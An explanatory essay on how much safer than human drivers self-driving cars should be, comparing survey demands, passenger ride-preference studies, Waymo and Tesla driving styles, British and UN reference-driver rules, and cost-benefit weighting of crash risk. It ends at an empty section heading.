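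People may ask for a self-driving taxi to be several times safer than an average driver partly because they doubt claims about its safety and want a margin in case those claims are wrong. If so, good evidence about the car's record could reduce the multiple they ask for. A developer who built the whole multiple into the planner's crash weight would then be making the car more cautious partly to make up for distrust.

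### Drivers who think they are better than average

Most drivers say they drive more safely than most other drivers. Psychologists call this the better-than-average effect, and it changes what "safer than a human driver" means to the person hearing it. *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?* (Nees, 2019) found the effect again in an online survey of American drivers. Most respondents wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed their own driving to be before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one, buy one, or allow them on public roads.

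Shariff and colleagues measured the effect in three studies with 4,566 people in total. In the first, a nationally representative sample of 1,745 Americans estimated what percentage of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, so the typical respondent claimed to be about three times as safe as the average driver. Half the sample also said how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it, and the other half said how safe a human ride-hailing driver would have to be.

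Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average human. Refusing makes sense for people who believe they crash a third as often as the average driver, because by their own estimate the car would crash more than two and a half times as often as they do. Whether people rated themselves safer than a given car was a better predictor of whether they would accept it than their age or gender.

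Some of these drivers may be right. A small number of very dangerous drivers raise the average crash rate, so most drivers could be safer than average. The first study also gave people no way to say that they were worse than average. In the second, Shariff and colleagues asked 896 Americans what percentage of the country's drivers they drove more safely than. The median answer was 76%, which does show a mistake, because only half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver.

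The second study is also flawed because its question about self-driving cars gave examples of cars that were 10% or 50% safer than the average human, but asked people what percentage of drivers the car should be safer than. These are different measures, and some respondents probably mixed them up. And a rank among drivers can't be converted into a safety multiple without knowing how crash risk varies across drivers.

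### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does as well as a human or better. Shariff and colleagues expected it to make people demand more safety from self-driving cars, and it did. In the first study, fewer people would ride with the machine than with a human driver when both were 75% or 90% safer than average. In the second, the same was true at all but the lowest levels of safety. A few enthusiasts reversed the pattern at the very bottom, where 19 people would ride in a self-driving car that ranked among the worst 1% of drivers but only one would ride with a human that bad.

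The third study, with 1,925 people recruited online, tested whether the demand would fall if people saw their own driving more realistically. Half of them read an explanation of the better-than-average effect that used driving as one example. Their average self-rating fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also became less demanding of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not change detectably. On average across both groups, people wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%.

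Shariff and colleagues conclude that people's views of their own driving may have little causal influence on how safe they want automated vehicles to be, though the two are correlated. This supports taking the demand seriously, because demand based only on overconfidence should have dropped once people became more modest about their driving. The finding leaves open whether the remaining difference is a bias to overcome or a preference to respect. Shariff and colleagues call it a bias and advise policy makers not to share the public's more irrational biases.

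People may reasonably want more safety from a technology that nobody has yet proved safe. Shariff and colleagues point out that proving a small advantage over human drivers could take billions of miles of driving. They also describe work by Koehler and Gershoff (2003) on betrayal aversion, a particular dislike of harm from things that are supposed to protect us. People awarded larger damages to the victims of a fire when a smoke alarm had caused it than when a refrigerator had. They also preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. The second vaccine looks better unless its harm is very severe. A planner that followed such preferences would accept more crashes overall to avoid causing a few.

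### Surveys in Britain and America

The figure of four to five comes from China and South Korea. Western surveys have asked different questions, and their answers support the claim that people want automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers more than they support any particular figure for how much safer.

Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a December 2024 survey in which the British firm DG Cities asked a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK whether they would use an automated vehicle. Only 3.7% would use one that was slightly less safe than a competent and careful human driver, while 36.8% would use one that was equally safe, 56.5% one that was slightly safer and about 75% one that was much safer. In a second survey, in February 2025, support for widespread introduction almost doubled when the promised effect was 10% fewer deaths and serious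 injuries instead of no change.

These people seem much easier to please than the Americans, only 11% of whom would ride in a car that was 10% safer, although the British survey compared the car with a careful driver rather than an average one. Some of the difference may come from the country or the year, but the form of the question probably matters a lot. "Slightly safer" sounds like a modest improvement, while 10% looks like a poor score on a slider that runs to 100%.

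People also tend to start from the wrong baseline. In the December survey, 92% underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, and the official figure was 29,711. Someone who believed that guess and wanted a fivefold improvement would have about 2,300 casualties in mind, a thirteenth of the official figure. Liu, Yang and Xu avoided some of this problem by showing people the statistics first.

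The UK Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, where people had time to discuss the issue and question experts. Participants described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, and knew little about collision rates. They often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the road incidents they discussed. They broadly accepted such a driver as the standard for automated vehicles once they understood that this meant driving better than average. People who think this way can say whether they want a car to be safer than most drivers, but any precise crash rate they give is partly a product of the researcher's questions.

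People who set a low safety bar won't always accept a self-driving vehicle. In Tennant and colleagues' survey of 1,890 people in the United States, 61% wanted a high bar, the same share as in Britain. The share was 72% among the most enthusiastic Americans and 58% among the rest. Of the 347 people who chose a low bar, 72% had already said they were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in one of these vehicles. Many of them seem to have dismissed both the technology and the question.

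### People who have ridden in driverless cars

Liu, Wang and Vincent's respondents could not have had much experience of self-driving cars, and the researchers suggested giving people rides before asking what risk they accept. Researchers could now ask many people who have already ridden in one. According to *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), the Chinese service Apollo Go had provided 17 million rides by November 2025.

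InTransition's *Safety Ranks #1 for Consumers of Robotaxis* reports a 2024 study by the market researcher J.D. Power in which 76% of American robotaxi riders were confident about riding in a fully automated vehicle, compared with 20% of the general public. In cities that had robotaxis, 34% of people who had never taken one were confident. Some of the gap between riders and other people is self-selection, because nervous people tend not to book robotaxis.

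In a British trial described in DG Cities' *Is the public ready for self-driving cars?*, the share of participants who believed self-driving cars were safe rose from 68.3% before the trial to 83.6% afterwards. Participants often described the vehicle as "cautious" and "measured", so its driving style may have contributed to the rise. But they were already far more positive than the country as a whole, where only 29.9% expected self-driving vehicles to be safer than traditional ones.

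In Counterpoint Research's *Survey* (2025), people in the United States and China who had used robotaxis still picked safety as the area most in need of improvement. In Britain, where few people have been able to ride in one, Opinium found in April 2026 that 71% of adults would choose a taxi with a human driver and 8% would choose a driverless one.

These figures measure confidence and preference, not how much risk people would accept. Repeating the Tianjin questions with experienced riders would be a much better test of whether people demand four to five times the safety mostly because the vehicles are unfamiliar. If these riders gave a multiple close to one, a developer could treat the higher figure as a temporary condition for launching the service. If they still gave four or five, it would be much harder to attribute the demand to unfamiliarity.

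## The case for driving as passengers want to be driven

People who have ridden in an automated vehicle can judge how it merged or braked without estimating a crash rate. Their judgements are a third kind of evidence about how a planner should drive. Researchers usually collect these judgements by giving people several rides in a simulator or test car, each in a different driving style, and asking which style they would choose.

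The argument for making passengers' choices the target is that they concern specific manoeuvres and come from people who are being driven. A planner can use a complaint that a merge felt tight to decide how large a gap to leave, but it can't use survey answers about yearly deaths that way. Recordings of driving also contain gaps, but drivers chose them, and users of an automated vehicle won't be driving.

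If people wanted the same things as passengers that they want as drivers, developers could copy each user's driving. Several groups have built systems that do this with inverse reinforcement learning, assuming that aggressive drivers want aggressive cars and cautious drivers want cautious ones.

### Fifteen students ride with their own driving

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested that assumption on 15 university students. In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile simulated route, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. In a later session, the students rode as passengers through four stretches of the route, each in four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one.

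The researchers did not tell the students that one of the rides was their own. To disguise it, they changed the scenery and the order of the stretches. They also smoothed out some of the sideways wobble, because people in a pilot study had recognised their own struggles with the simulator's controls.

The students rated each ride for comfort, safety, similarity to their own driving and how much they would want it for everyday use. The researchers separately gave each ride a defensiveness score, based on measurements such as following distance, how early the car braked for a junction and how fast it turned.

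Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one stretch. That count means little by itself, because almost anyone choosing at random among four rides would pick someone else's at least once in four tries. The stronger evidence is that students, on average, preferred rides more defensive than their own driving. A difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 80 times. But this calculation treats each student's choice on each stretch as independent, so the result is less certain than it looks.

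The difference was clear on only two of the four stretches. On one, the car had to change lanes around a slow vehicle while another approached fast in the next lane. On the other, it stopped at a light and then turned left. On a third stretch, several students had driven more defensively than the "defensive" car, and the ride students preferred was, on average, more aggressive than their own driving. One student complained that a ride based on their own driving gave "a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

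On each stretch, 46 to 67% of the students failed to identify their own style, and 80 to 93% preferred the ride they thought was most like theirs. The defensiveness of the ride students believed was their own correlated at .86 with that of the ride they preferred, but at only .40 with that of their actual driving.

Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. The correlation could also arise because people who think well of their own driving assume that any ride they enjoyed resembles it. Under either explanation, a recording of the user's driving is a poor guide to the ride the user wants.

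### Learning from passengers' choices

Suppose a developer records a car's owner driving for a month and fits a cost function to the recordings. Even with an excellent fit, the owner could dislike the ride, because the weights describe how the owner drives, which may differ from how they want to be driven. More recordings wouldn't fix this. Asking owners to demonstrate the ride they want may not work either, since many of them can't tell which driving style is their own.

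The method itself doesn't require a driver, because the formula that turns choices into weights works for any choice between two trajectories. In the earlier invented example, drivers took the tighter of two gaps, which saved four seconds, 70% of the time. They acted as if its extra closeness cost about 3.2 seconds of delay. Suppose the same people now ride through both gaps as passengers and choose the tighter one only 30% of the time. Then

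$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} = e^{4-w}$$

and $w$ is about 4.85 seconds. A planner with the drivers' weight would take the tighter gap more than twice as often as one with the passengers' weight, though both weights came from the same people.

Like the drivers' weight, the passengers' weight doesn't give a crash weight by itself.

### Control and speed

Control is the usual explanation for why people prefer different driving as passengers than as drivers. In *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, Horswill and McKenna (1999) showed 96 drivers video of traffic filmed from a car. They asked half to imagine driving and half to imagine being a passenger. Those who imagined driving chose to go about 10 km/h faster than the car in the video, while those who imagined being a passenger chose to go about 6 km/h faster. Horswill and McKenna suggest that drivers accept more risk because they have an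 illusion of control.

They also measured following distance, overtaking and the gaps people would pull out into, and found no significant difference between the groups. The experiment supports giving passengers a slower ride, but not necessarily a wider gap at the left turn. Control may still affect the gaps some people accept. Hammond and Horswill, in *The influence of desire for control on drivers' risk-taking behaviour*, found that drivers with a strong desire for control chose faster speeds and were willing to pull out into smaller gaps.

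Starkey and Charlton (2020), in *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads*, studied the question on real roads in New Zealand. Thirteen people drove a 180 km route, 10 rode it as passengers, and 14 watched video of it. All rated the risk at the same 13 places, from 1 to 10. The drivers gave the lowest ratings and the people watching video gave the highest. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference between drivers and passengers was only marginal (p = .075). So the evidence from actual passengers supports the same conclusion as Horswill and McKenna's, but more weakly. Starkey and Charlton also doubt that video tasks like Horswill and McKenna's accurately measure drivers' sense of risk.

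### Later studies of people's own style

Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, studied steering on a winding rural road in Germany using a much more realistic simulator, with a full car cabin on a moving platform. The computer controlled the speed even when participants were steering, so drivers differed mainly in how they positioned the car. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness.

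The remaining 32 rode in four styles, in dry weather and in rain. One replayed the participant's own steering, which the researchers had secretly recorded. Another, the "rail" style, aimed for the centre of the lane. The passive style cut corners very little, accelerated gently and moved away from oncoming trucks, while the sportive style cut corners and accelerated hard. The researchers based the last three styles on measurements of real drivers.

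| Average rating | Passive | Rail | Own driving | Sportive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride comfort (out of 10) | 8.4 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Satisfaction (out of 10) | 8.3 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Trust in the system (out of 5) | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

People preferred the passive style to a replay of their own driving, which only 18% clearly recognised as theirs. But some of the preference may be for smoothness rather than caution. The replay included any mistakes people made in an unfamiliar simulator, and even the rail style, which used average drivers' limits on acceleration, scored higher than the replay.

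Earlier studies conflict on whether people prefer their own driving style. Haselberger and colleagues cite four in which people did and two, including Basu and colleagues', in which they did not. Some of the conflict may arise because the studies compared people's own style with different alternatives. A person can prefer their own driving to a stranger's and still like a gentle automated style better than either.

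*MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that starts from a person's own driving style and makes it more or less aggressive. The researchers recorded 30 people driving on a simulated highway and trained a network to summarise each person's style in three numbers. The network used these numbers to predict the person's speed, following distance, lane changes and score on a questionnaire about aggressive driving. To make the car more cautious, they adjusted the three numbers to lower the predicted score.

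Another 24 people then drove the simulator and rode with a copy of their own style, as well as versions that the system had shifted 15 points up or down on the questionnaire's 11-to-55 scale. More than 20% preferred the aggressive version and more than 25% preferred the cautious one. People who scored high on conscientiousness tended to favour the cautious car. Those who described themselves as fast drivers rated the aggressive car as more competent and trustworthy than the copy of their own driving. Yusof and colleagues, by contrast, had found that aggressive drivers had an especially strong preference for defensive cars.

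If Schrum and colleagues are right, making every car a fixed amount more cautious than its owner would suit some people and annoy others. Their groups are too small to estimate how many. They also warn that they measured only correlations, so personality may not have caused the preferences.

Most of the studies that Haselberger and colleagues compare had fewer than 50 participants, and only two took place on real highways in ordinary traffic. But they list 11 in which people generally preferred a passive style, including work from Japan, Britain, Canada, Sweden, Germany and the United States. In the Swedish study, by Ekman and colleagues, a person posed as the automated system, and passengers trusted the defensive version more. This many results in the same direction are unlikely to be an accident of sampling.

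But repetition doesn't remove a bias that the studies share. Most participants were new to automated driving, rode for only minutes, and had nowhere they needed to be. A slower, defensive ride hardly inconveniences a student in a simulator, so preferences from ride studies share some of the weakness of survey answers.

### Waymo becomes more assertive

Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported for *The Wall Street Journal* that Waymo had been making its robotaxis "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her that the company needed the change to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He gave the example of a human driver crossing the double yellow line to get past a stopped delivery truck, which a Waymo will now do as well.

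Jennifer Jeffries, a regular rider who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, used to avoid them for trips downtown and had once been stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now happily takes them downtown, though she sometimes thinks from the back seat that the car has passed very close to something. Her choice reveals a preference, formed as a passenger, for a bolder car than the simulator studies would suggest. A handful of interviews can't show how many riders agree with her.

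People outside the cars were less pleased. A Waymo started accelerating while Marc Schreiber was on a crosswalk, as soon as he had passed its front. Police in San Bruno stopped another after an illegal U-turn. In KRWG's radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said that Waymos used to give way whenever they reached a four-way stop at the same time as another car, but are now more likely to go.

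### Tesla lets the driver choose

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human must watch the road and remains responsible. An early version offered three styles called Chill, Average and Assertive. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes*, Average and Assertive could roll through stop signs, which is illegal.

Tesla's owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, now defines five driving profiles. Sloth stays under the speed limit, Chill keeps to slower lanes, and Standard goes with the flow of traffic. Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max goes further on both. Sloth is the default. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) suggests that this lets nervous beginners build confidence, but that is the site's interpretation, not Tesla's stated reason.

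Tesla tested a Mad Max mode in 2018 and withdrew it after a public outcry, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*. When the mode returned in October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about it. The agency was already investigating 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations under Full Self-Driving, including 14 crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). In June 2026, a reviewer for The Driven in Australia found only four driving styles, and Mad Max was not among them.

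The update that brought back Mad Max also drew a different complaint from owners, because it replaced the setting for an exact maximum speed with one for driving style. According to the Chinese news report *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (凤凰网, 2026), Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, indicated in August 2026 that the company had no plans to restore the old setting and was working to fit the car to drivers' preferences. Some owners found Standard too fast, while others found that Mad Max sometimes drove below the speed limit. Some said they often took over because the speed was wrong.

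These complaints suggest that a single scale from timid to bold is too crude. An owner may want brisk lane changes at a legal speed, and no setting offers that combination. Schrum and colleagues' simulator data also suggest this, because the shortest distance people left to the car ahead was not significantly related to how aggressively they drove overall. A cost function can give each of these preferences its own weight.

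### Whether passengers can feel crash risk

Passengers feel hard braking and see how close other cars come, but they can't feel the difference between a one-in-a-million and a one-in-ten-million chance of a crash. At the invented odds for the left turn, someone whose car took the five-second gap every day for 50 years would have less than a 2% chance of ever crashing on that turn. That passenger would learn almost nothing from a lifetime of comfortable rides about whether the gap was a good idea.

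Defenders of the passenger's view can answer that comfort and safety often go together. *The development, validation, and application of a video-based technique* (1999) linked the speeds drivers chose in a video test to their involvement in speed-related accidents, and lower speed is the best-supported passenger preference. Haselberger and colleagues' participants were more relaxed with the style that moved furthest from oncoming trucks, though only 15% clearly noticed differences in how the car reacted to the trucks. A rough ride can also injure people without a collision. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres in Waymo and Zoox robotaxis have hurt test drivers, some of whom needed months off work.

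This answer works for speed and harsh braking, but it fails when a dangerous choice feels smooth. A car that glides into a short gap may be more pleasant to ride in than one that waits and then pulls away sharply. Basu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the car already satisfies its safety constraints and that passengers choose among the remaining ways to drive. That is sensible, but it means passengers choose a driving style only after someone else has decided how much weight to give crashes.

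### People outside the car

When passengers prefer wider gaps and lower speeds, driving that way also protects pedestrians, so giving passengers what they want often helps everyone. Excessive caution also disrupts other road users, as Ludwick points out. Passengers' interests conflict with pedestrians' when the passenger is in a hurry. Schreiber gained nothing from the seconds that a Waymo's rider saved at his crosswalk, and nobody asked him which driving style he preferred.

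Waymo's crash record gives little sign that the bolder style has injured more people. Waymo (2026) reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 84% fewer involving cyclists than human drivers in the same areas, over more than 220 million miles to the end of March 2026, though that total includes miles from both before and after the change. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 serious crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, a period that covers the reports of assertive driving, and concludes that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them.

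Crash counts don't measure the fright that near misses cause. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a CNN investigation found close calls between Waymos and pedestrians or cyclists. A planner that learned only from riders' ratings would ignore these close calls unless they bothered the riders too.

Selectable styles sharpen the conflict, because a person who chooses Mad Max saves time while the people nearby share the added risk. Some governments are unwilling to leave that choice to the occupant. Sweden has urged the European Union not to approve Tesla's system across the bloc unless Tesla stops it from exceeding posted speed limits, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*.

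## The case for a publicly set standard

Every manoeuvre puts some risk on people who did not choose to use the car, like Marc Schreiber on the crosswalk. Supporters of a publicly set target argue that neither drivers' habits nor survey answers protect these people enough.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the driver at the left turn treats being hurt in a crash as equivalent to 8 million seconds of delay and ignores harm to everyone else. Waiting is better only if a crash counts as more than about 11 million seconds, so taking the five-second gap is the better choice for this driver. If a crash would hurt the people in the oncoming car just as badly, the full harm is 16 million seconds and the car should wait. A planner that learned from this driver would also ignore the people in the oncoming car. Real drivers care about hurting others and fear prosecution and higher insurance premiums,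 so they probably ignore less of the harm than this, but a recording doesn't show how much they ignore.

Surveys include pedestrians, but they pool everyone's answers, so people who mostly drive can outnumber people who mostly walk. A public body can instead define a reference driver in law and require vehicles to match it, or put a price on deaths, injuries and lost time and look for the policy with the greatest net benefit.

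### The careful and competent driver in British law

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses "careful and competent human drivers" as its reference. It requires the Secretary of State for Transport to publish safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as those drivers and for safer roads overall. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to travel to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of a traffic infraction.

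The phrase "competent and careful driver" comes from criminal law. In Britain, driving below the standard of such a driver is careless driving, and driving far below it is dangerous driving. Courts apply the test to what someone did on one occasion, not to how often they crash.

The government published draft principles in its June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, and the final version should go before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the trade body for British insurance brokers. The draft sets the standard equal to that of careful and competent drivers, not above it. *Automated vehicles* argues that this is already higher than the average, which includes drivers who are drunk, distracted, or skilled but not always careful.

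Most of the ten draft principles describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and being considerate around children and cyclists. One covers learning from demonstrations. Any human driving data a developer relies on should represent comparable places and British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. A developer could not justify a short following distance by showing that most drivers keep one.

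Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought that careful and competent driving was too low a standard for machines with such good sensors. The government mainly replies in *Automated vehicles* that nobody has a measurable definition of better driving, and that a British standard above the international one would delay vehicles that could make the roads safer.

It also rejected a numerical target, such as having a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, crash rates differ between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Crash statistics also become available only after the vehicles are on the road, too late to inform the decision to authorise them.

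The government's approach assumes that if each vehicle behaves as careful people do, the fleet will crash as rarely as they do. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a vehicle that keeps a careful distance from other vehicles can still crash often if its perception is poor. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the government to report every year on how the vehicles perform.

Countries are still working out how to apply the idea. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a tougher reference driver, someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance for the UN's rules that would let manufacturers use either a reference driver or a set of behaviours (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026).

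### The driver model in UN Regulation 157

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that countries well beyond Europe apply. Its Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on highways, at up to 130 km/h, and hand control back to the driver when necessary. It took effect in January 2021, and United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it. The regulation goes further than the British principles by defining its reference driver in numbers.

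A UNECE regulation gives two driver models as guidance for deciding which collisions a competent and careful human driver could have prevented. Both models can only brake, and the regulation applies them to three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead swerves away to reveal an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly.

One model has a fixed reaction time. When a car in the next lane drifts more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774g, a hard emergency stop.

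If the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the car cutting in is travelling at 40 km/h, the gap shrinks by 5.6 metres every second. The model driver loses 6.4 metres before touching the brake, 2.9 metres while the brakes build up, and 0.7 metres more before the speeds match. It can therefore avoid a collision only if the cut-in starts at least about 10 metres ahead. The model differs from the average driver mainly because it never looks away. Someone who glanced at a phone for one extra second would need nearly 16 metres.

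The other model brakes in anticipation, gently when the gap becomes uncomfortable and harder as a collision becomes more likely, up to 6 metres per second squared.

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (2024), Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman checked both models against 38 real near-crashes in which a car cut in front of an American volunteer. They removed the volunteer's braking from a reconstruction of each event and let each model respond instead. The fixed-reaction model generally braked later than the volunteers and crashed in three cases. The anticipating model braked much earlier, possibly because it reacts too strongly to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the fixed-reaction model isn't competent and careful enough, and that the anticipating model is too careful.

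The three crashes are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers used only near-crashes. Every volunteer in the sample had avoided a crash, so even a model exactly as good as the volunteers would probably crash in a few of these scenes. The difference in braking times is harder to dismiss. It suggests that a regulator who turns "careful and competent" into a formula can easily set a standard well below or well above what the words mean.

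Parts of the regulation are binding and don't depend on either model. At 60 km/h, for example, the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds behind the car ahead. It must also avoid a collision in some cut-ins. In these, the other car's sideways drift must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that car is 0.3 metres over the lane line, and the rule then allows 0.35 seconds to react. That gives the automated car a little over a second in all, about as long as the model driver has. The regulation doesn't cover left turns across traffic.

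In June 2026 the same UN body adopted rules for fully automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as Regulation 185. The rules require automated vehicles to drive at least as safely as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), and require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after release. The British government expects the regulation to take effect in early 2027.

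### American and European rules

US federal law has no reference driver. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and nobody approves a car before it goes on sale. NHTSA can order a recall if a vehicle presents an "unreasonable risk" of crashes, death or injury. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, found no state or federal rule that barred an automated vehicle for exceeding a set crash rate.

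The United States supported the new UN rules, but NHTSA would have to adopt them before they could bind American manufacturers. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, explains that the UN's global text sets no single pass mark and relies instead on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough.

The European Union comes closer to setting a number. Its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, though manufacturers may use other measures. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death per 300 million miles. The American rate in 2024 was about 3.6 times as high.

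### How far careful driving is from average driving

Goodall estimated the difference from a study that recorded more than 3,500 Americans over 30 million miles. Sober, rested, attentive and cautious driving made up 18.7% of the driving but only 12.3% of the crashes, so its crash rate was about a third below the average, at 13.5 per million miles instead of 20.2. These rates are much higher than the national figures because they include unreported minor bumps. The safety multiple is therefore about 1.5.

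The factor is probably larger for deaths, because impaired drivers cause a disproportionate share of them. But 1.5 is still far below the four to five that Liu and colleagues' respondents wanted. A vehicle could match a careful and competent driver and still have a crash rate that many people would reject in a survey.

Ordinary people also seem able to drive more safely than the legal standard of a careful driver requires. Drivers with a child in the back seat crashed only about half as often as Goodall's model driver, though some of that difference must reflect who these drivers are and when they travel.

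### Putting a price on risk

Cost-benefit analysis compares the benefits of a safer manoeuvre or stricter rule with the time and money it takes, counting everyone affected, so it doesn't need a reference driver. To do this, governments use the value of a statistical life, the total people will pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million for 2023 and raises the figure as prices and incomes grow. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to cut their own risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death.

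A crash weight can be calculated from this. The United States had one road death for every 158 police-reported crashes in 2024, so deaths account for about $84,000 of the cost of an average police-reported crash. If an hour of delay costs $20, an illustrative round figure, that equals about 4,200 hours of delay, or 15 million seconds. The break-even weight at the left turn was 11 million seconds, so a planner using this weight would not take the five-second gap, even without counting injuries and damage.

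Small changes in what is counted can change the answer. With two people in the car, each losing ten seconds, the weight per second of the car's delay falls to 7.5 million and the planner takes the gap. Counting the drivers queuing behind would lower the weight further, and counting injuries would raise it. Crashes during turns across fast traffic are also fatal more often than the average crash. A government has to decide which of these to count, and that choice is as much political as technical.

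The official value of a statistical life itself draws on revealed preference. It rests mainly on studies of how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, and economists have also inferred such values from how fast people choose to drive. It is a public standard because a government department picks one figure, publishes it and applies it to everybody, so a pedestrian's life counts for as much as a passenger's.

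### Deploying early or waiting

The best-known analysis of this kind counts only lives. In their 2017 RAND report, Kalra and Groves compared policies that would allow automated vehicles on sale once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. They modelled American road deaths over several decades, varying how quickly the vehicles improved and how quickly people adopted them. In the short term, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter policies under nearly all conditions, in some cases hundreds of thousands more. In the long term, it saved more under every condition they tried, in many cases by more than half a million lives.

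Very little of that can come from the first, barely safer cars. If cars that are 10% safer cover a tenth of all miles, they prevent 1% of road deaths, which is about 390 a year at the 2024 level, or fewer than 4,000 over ten years. If cars that are 90% safer later covered 80% of miles, they would prevent about 28,000 deaths a year, so reaching that point five years sooner would save about 140,000 people.

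The case for deploying early therefore depends on the assumption that doing so makes much safer cars widespread sooner. It fails if early crashes frighten people away, a danger Shariff and colleagues warn about. It is weaker if developers can improve their systems in simulation, because the wait for a safer car is then shorter.

*Automated vehicles* cites peer-reviewed research that found Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. A rule requiring a 75% reduction might not have kept those cars off the road, but it could still keep out a newer company whose cars are 20% safer than human drivers.

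### Who gets hurt

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Koopman, a safety engineer, and Widen, a law professor, object to judging automated vehicles by net deaths alone. They ask readers to imagine automated vehicles that halve road deaths, but harm only children getting on or off school buses. They also quote Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians, which saves 900 lives overall but shifts risk from occupants to pedestrians.

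Koopman and Widen also object that a careless act should count as careless even if the fleet as a whole is safer than people. A driver with a perfect record who runs a red light and kills someone is still guilty, and they write that saving 1,000 lives earns nobody "a coupon for one free homicide". They think software should meet the same standard in each case, with the manufacturer answerable for it.

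They also doubt that anyone can measure net deaths early enough to be useful. When they wrote, robotaxi companies were claiming one to three million miles each. Waymo has since passed 220 million, but at the 2024 national rate human drivers would have killed only two or three people over that distance, so it is still too short to show much about a modest improvement in deaths. The comparison also has to be between similar roads. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times the death rate of the safest, a difference as large as the safety multiple that people ask for.

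Defenders of the net figure can reply that the 1,000 car occupants in Goodall's example are real people too, though they are harder to picture because nobody will ever know which of them would have died. A rule that keeps the vehicle off the road to protect 100 pedestrians lets those 1,000 occupants die.

This reply is strong when regulators can only release the vehicle or ban it, but they usually have other options. If every death came from one fault, such as failing to notice children near school buses, the manufacturer could fix that fault and keep the rest of the benefit. American recalls tend to work this way, since NHTSA usually acts against a particular dangerous feature rather than a whole vehicle. A net figure can therefore help regulators decide whether to allow automated vehicles at all, but it is a poor guide to which faults a manufacturer may leave unrepaired.

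The two sides are also closer than the word "tyranny" suggests. Koopman and Widen want vehicles to be at least as safe as human drivers overall and to meet further conditions. Britain's draft principles similarly combine an overall goal, improving road safety for all, with the condition that no group faces a disproportionate increase in risk.

### Rolling through stop signs

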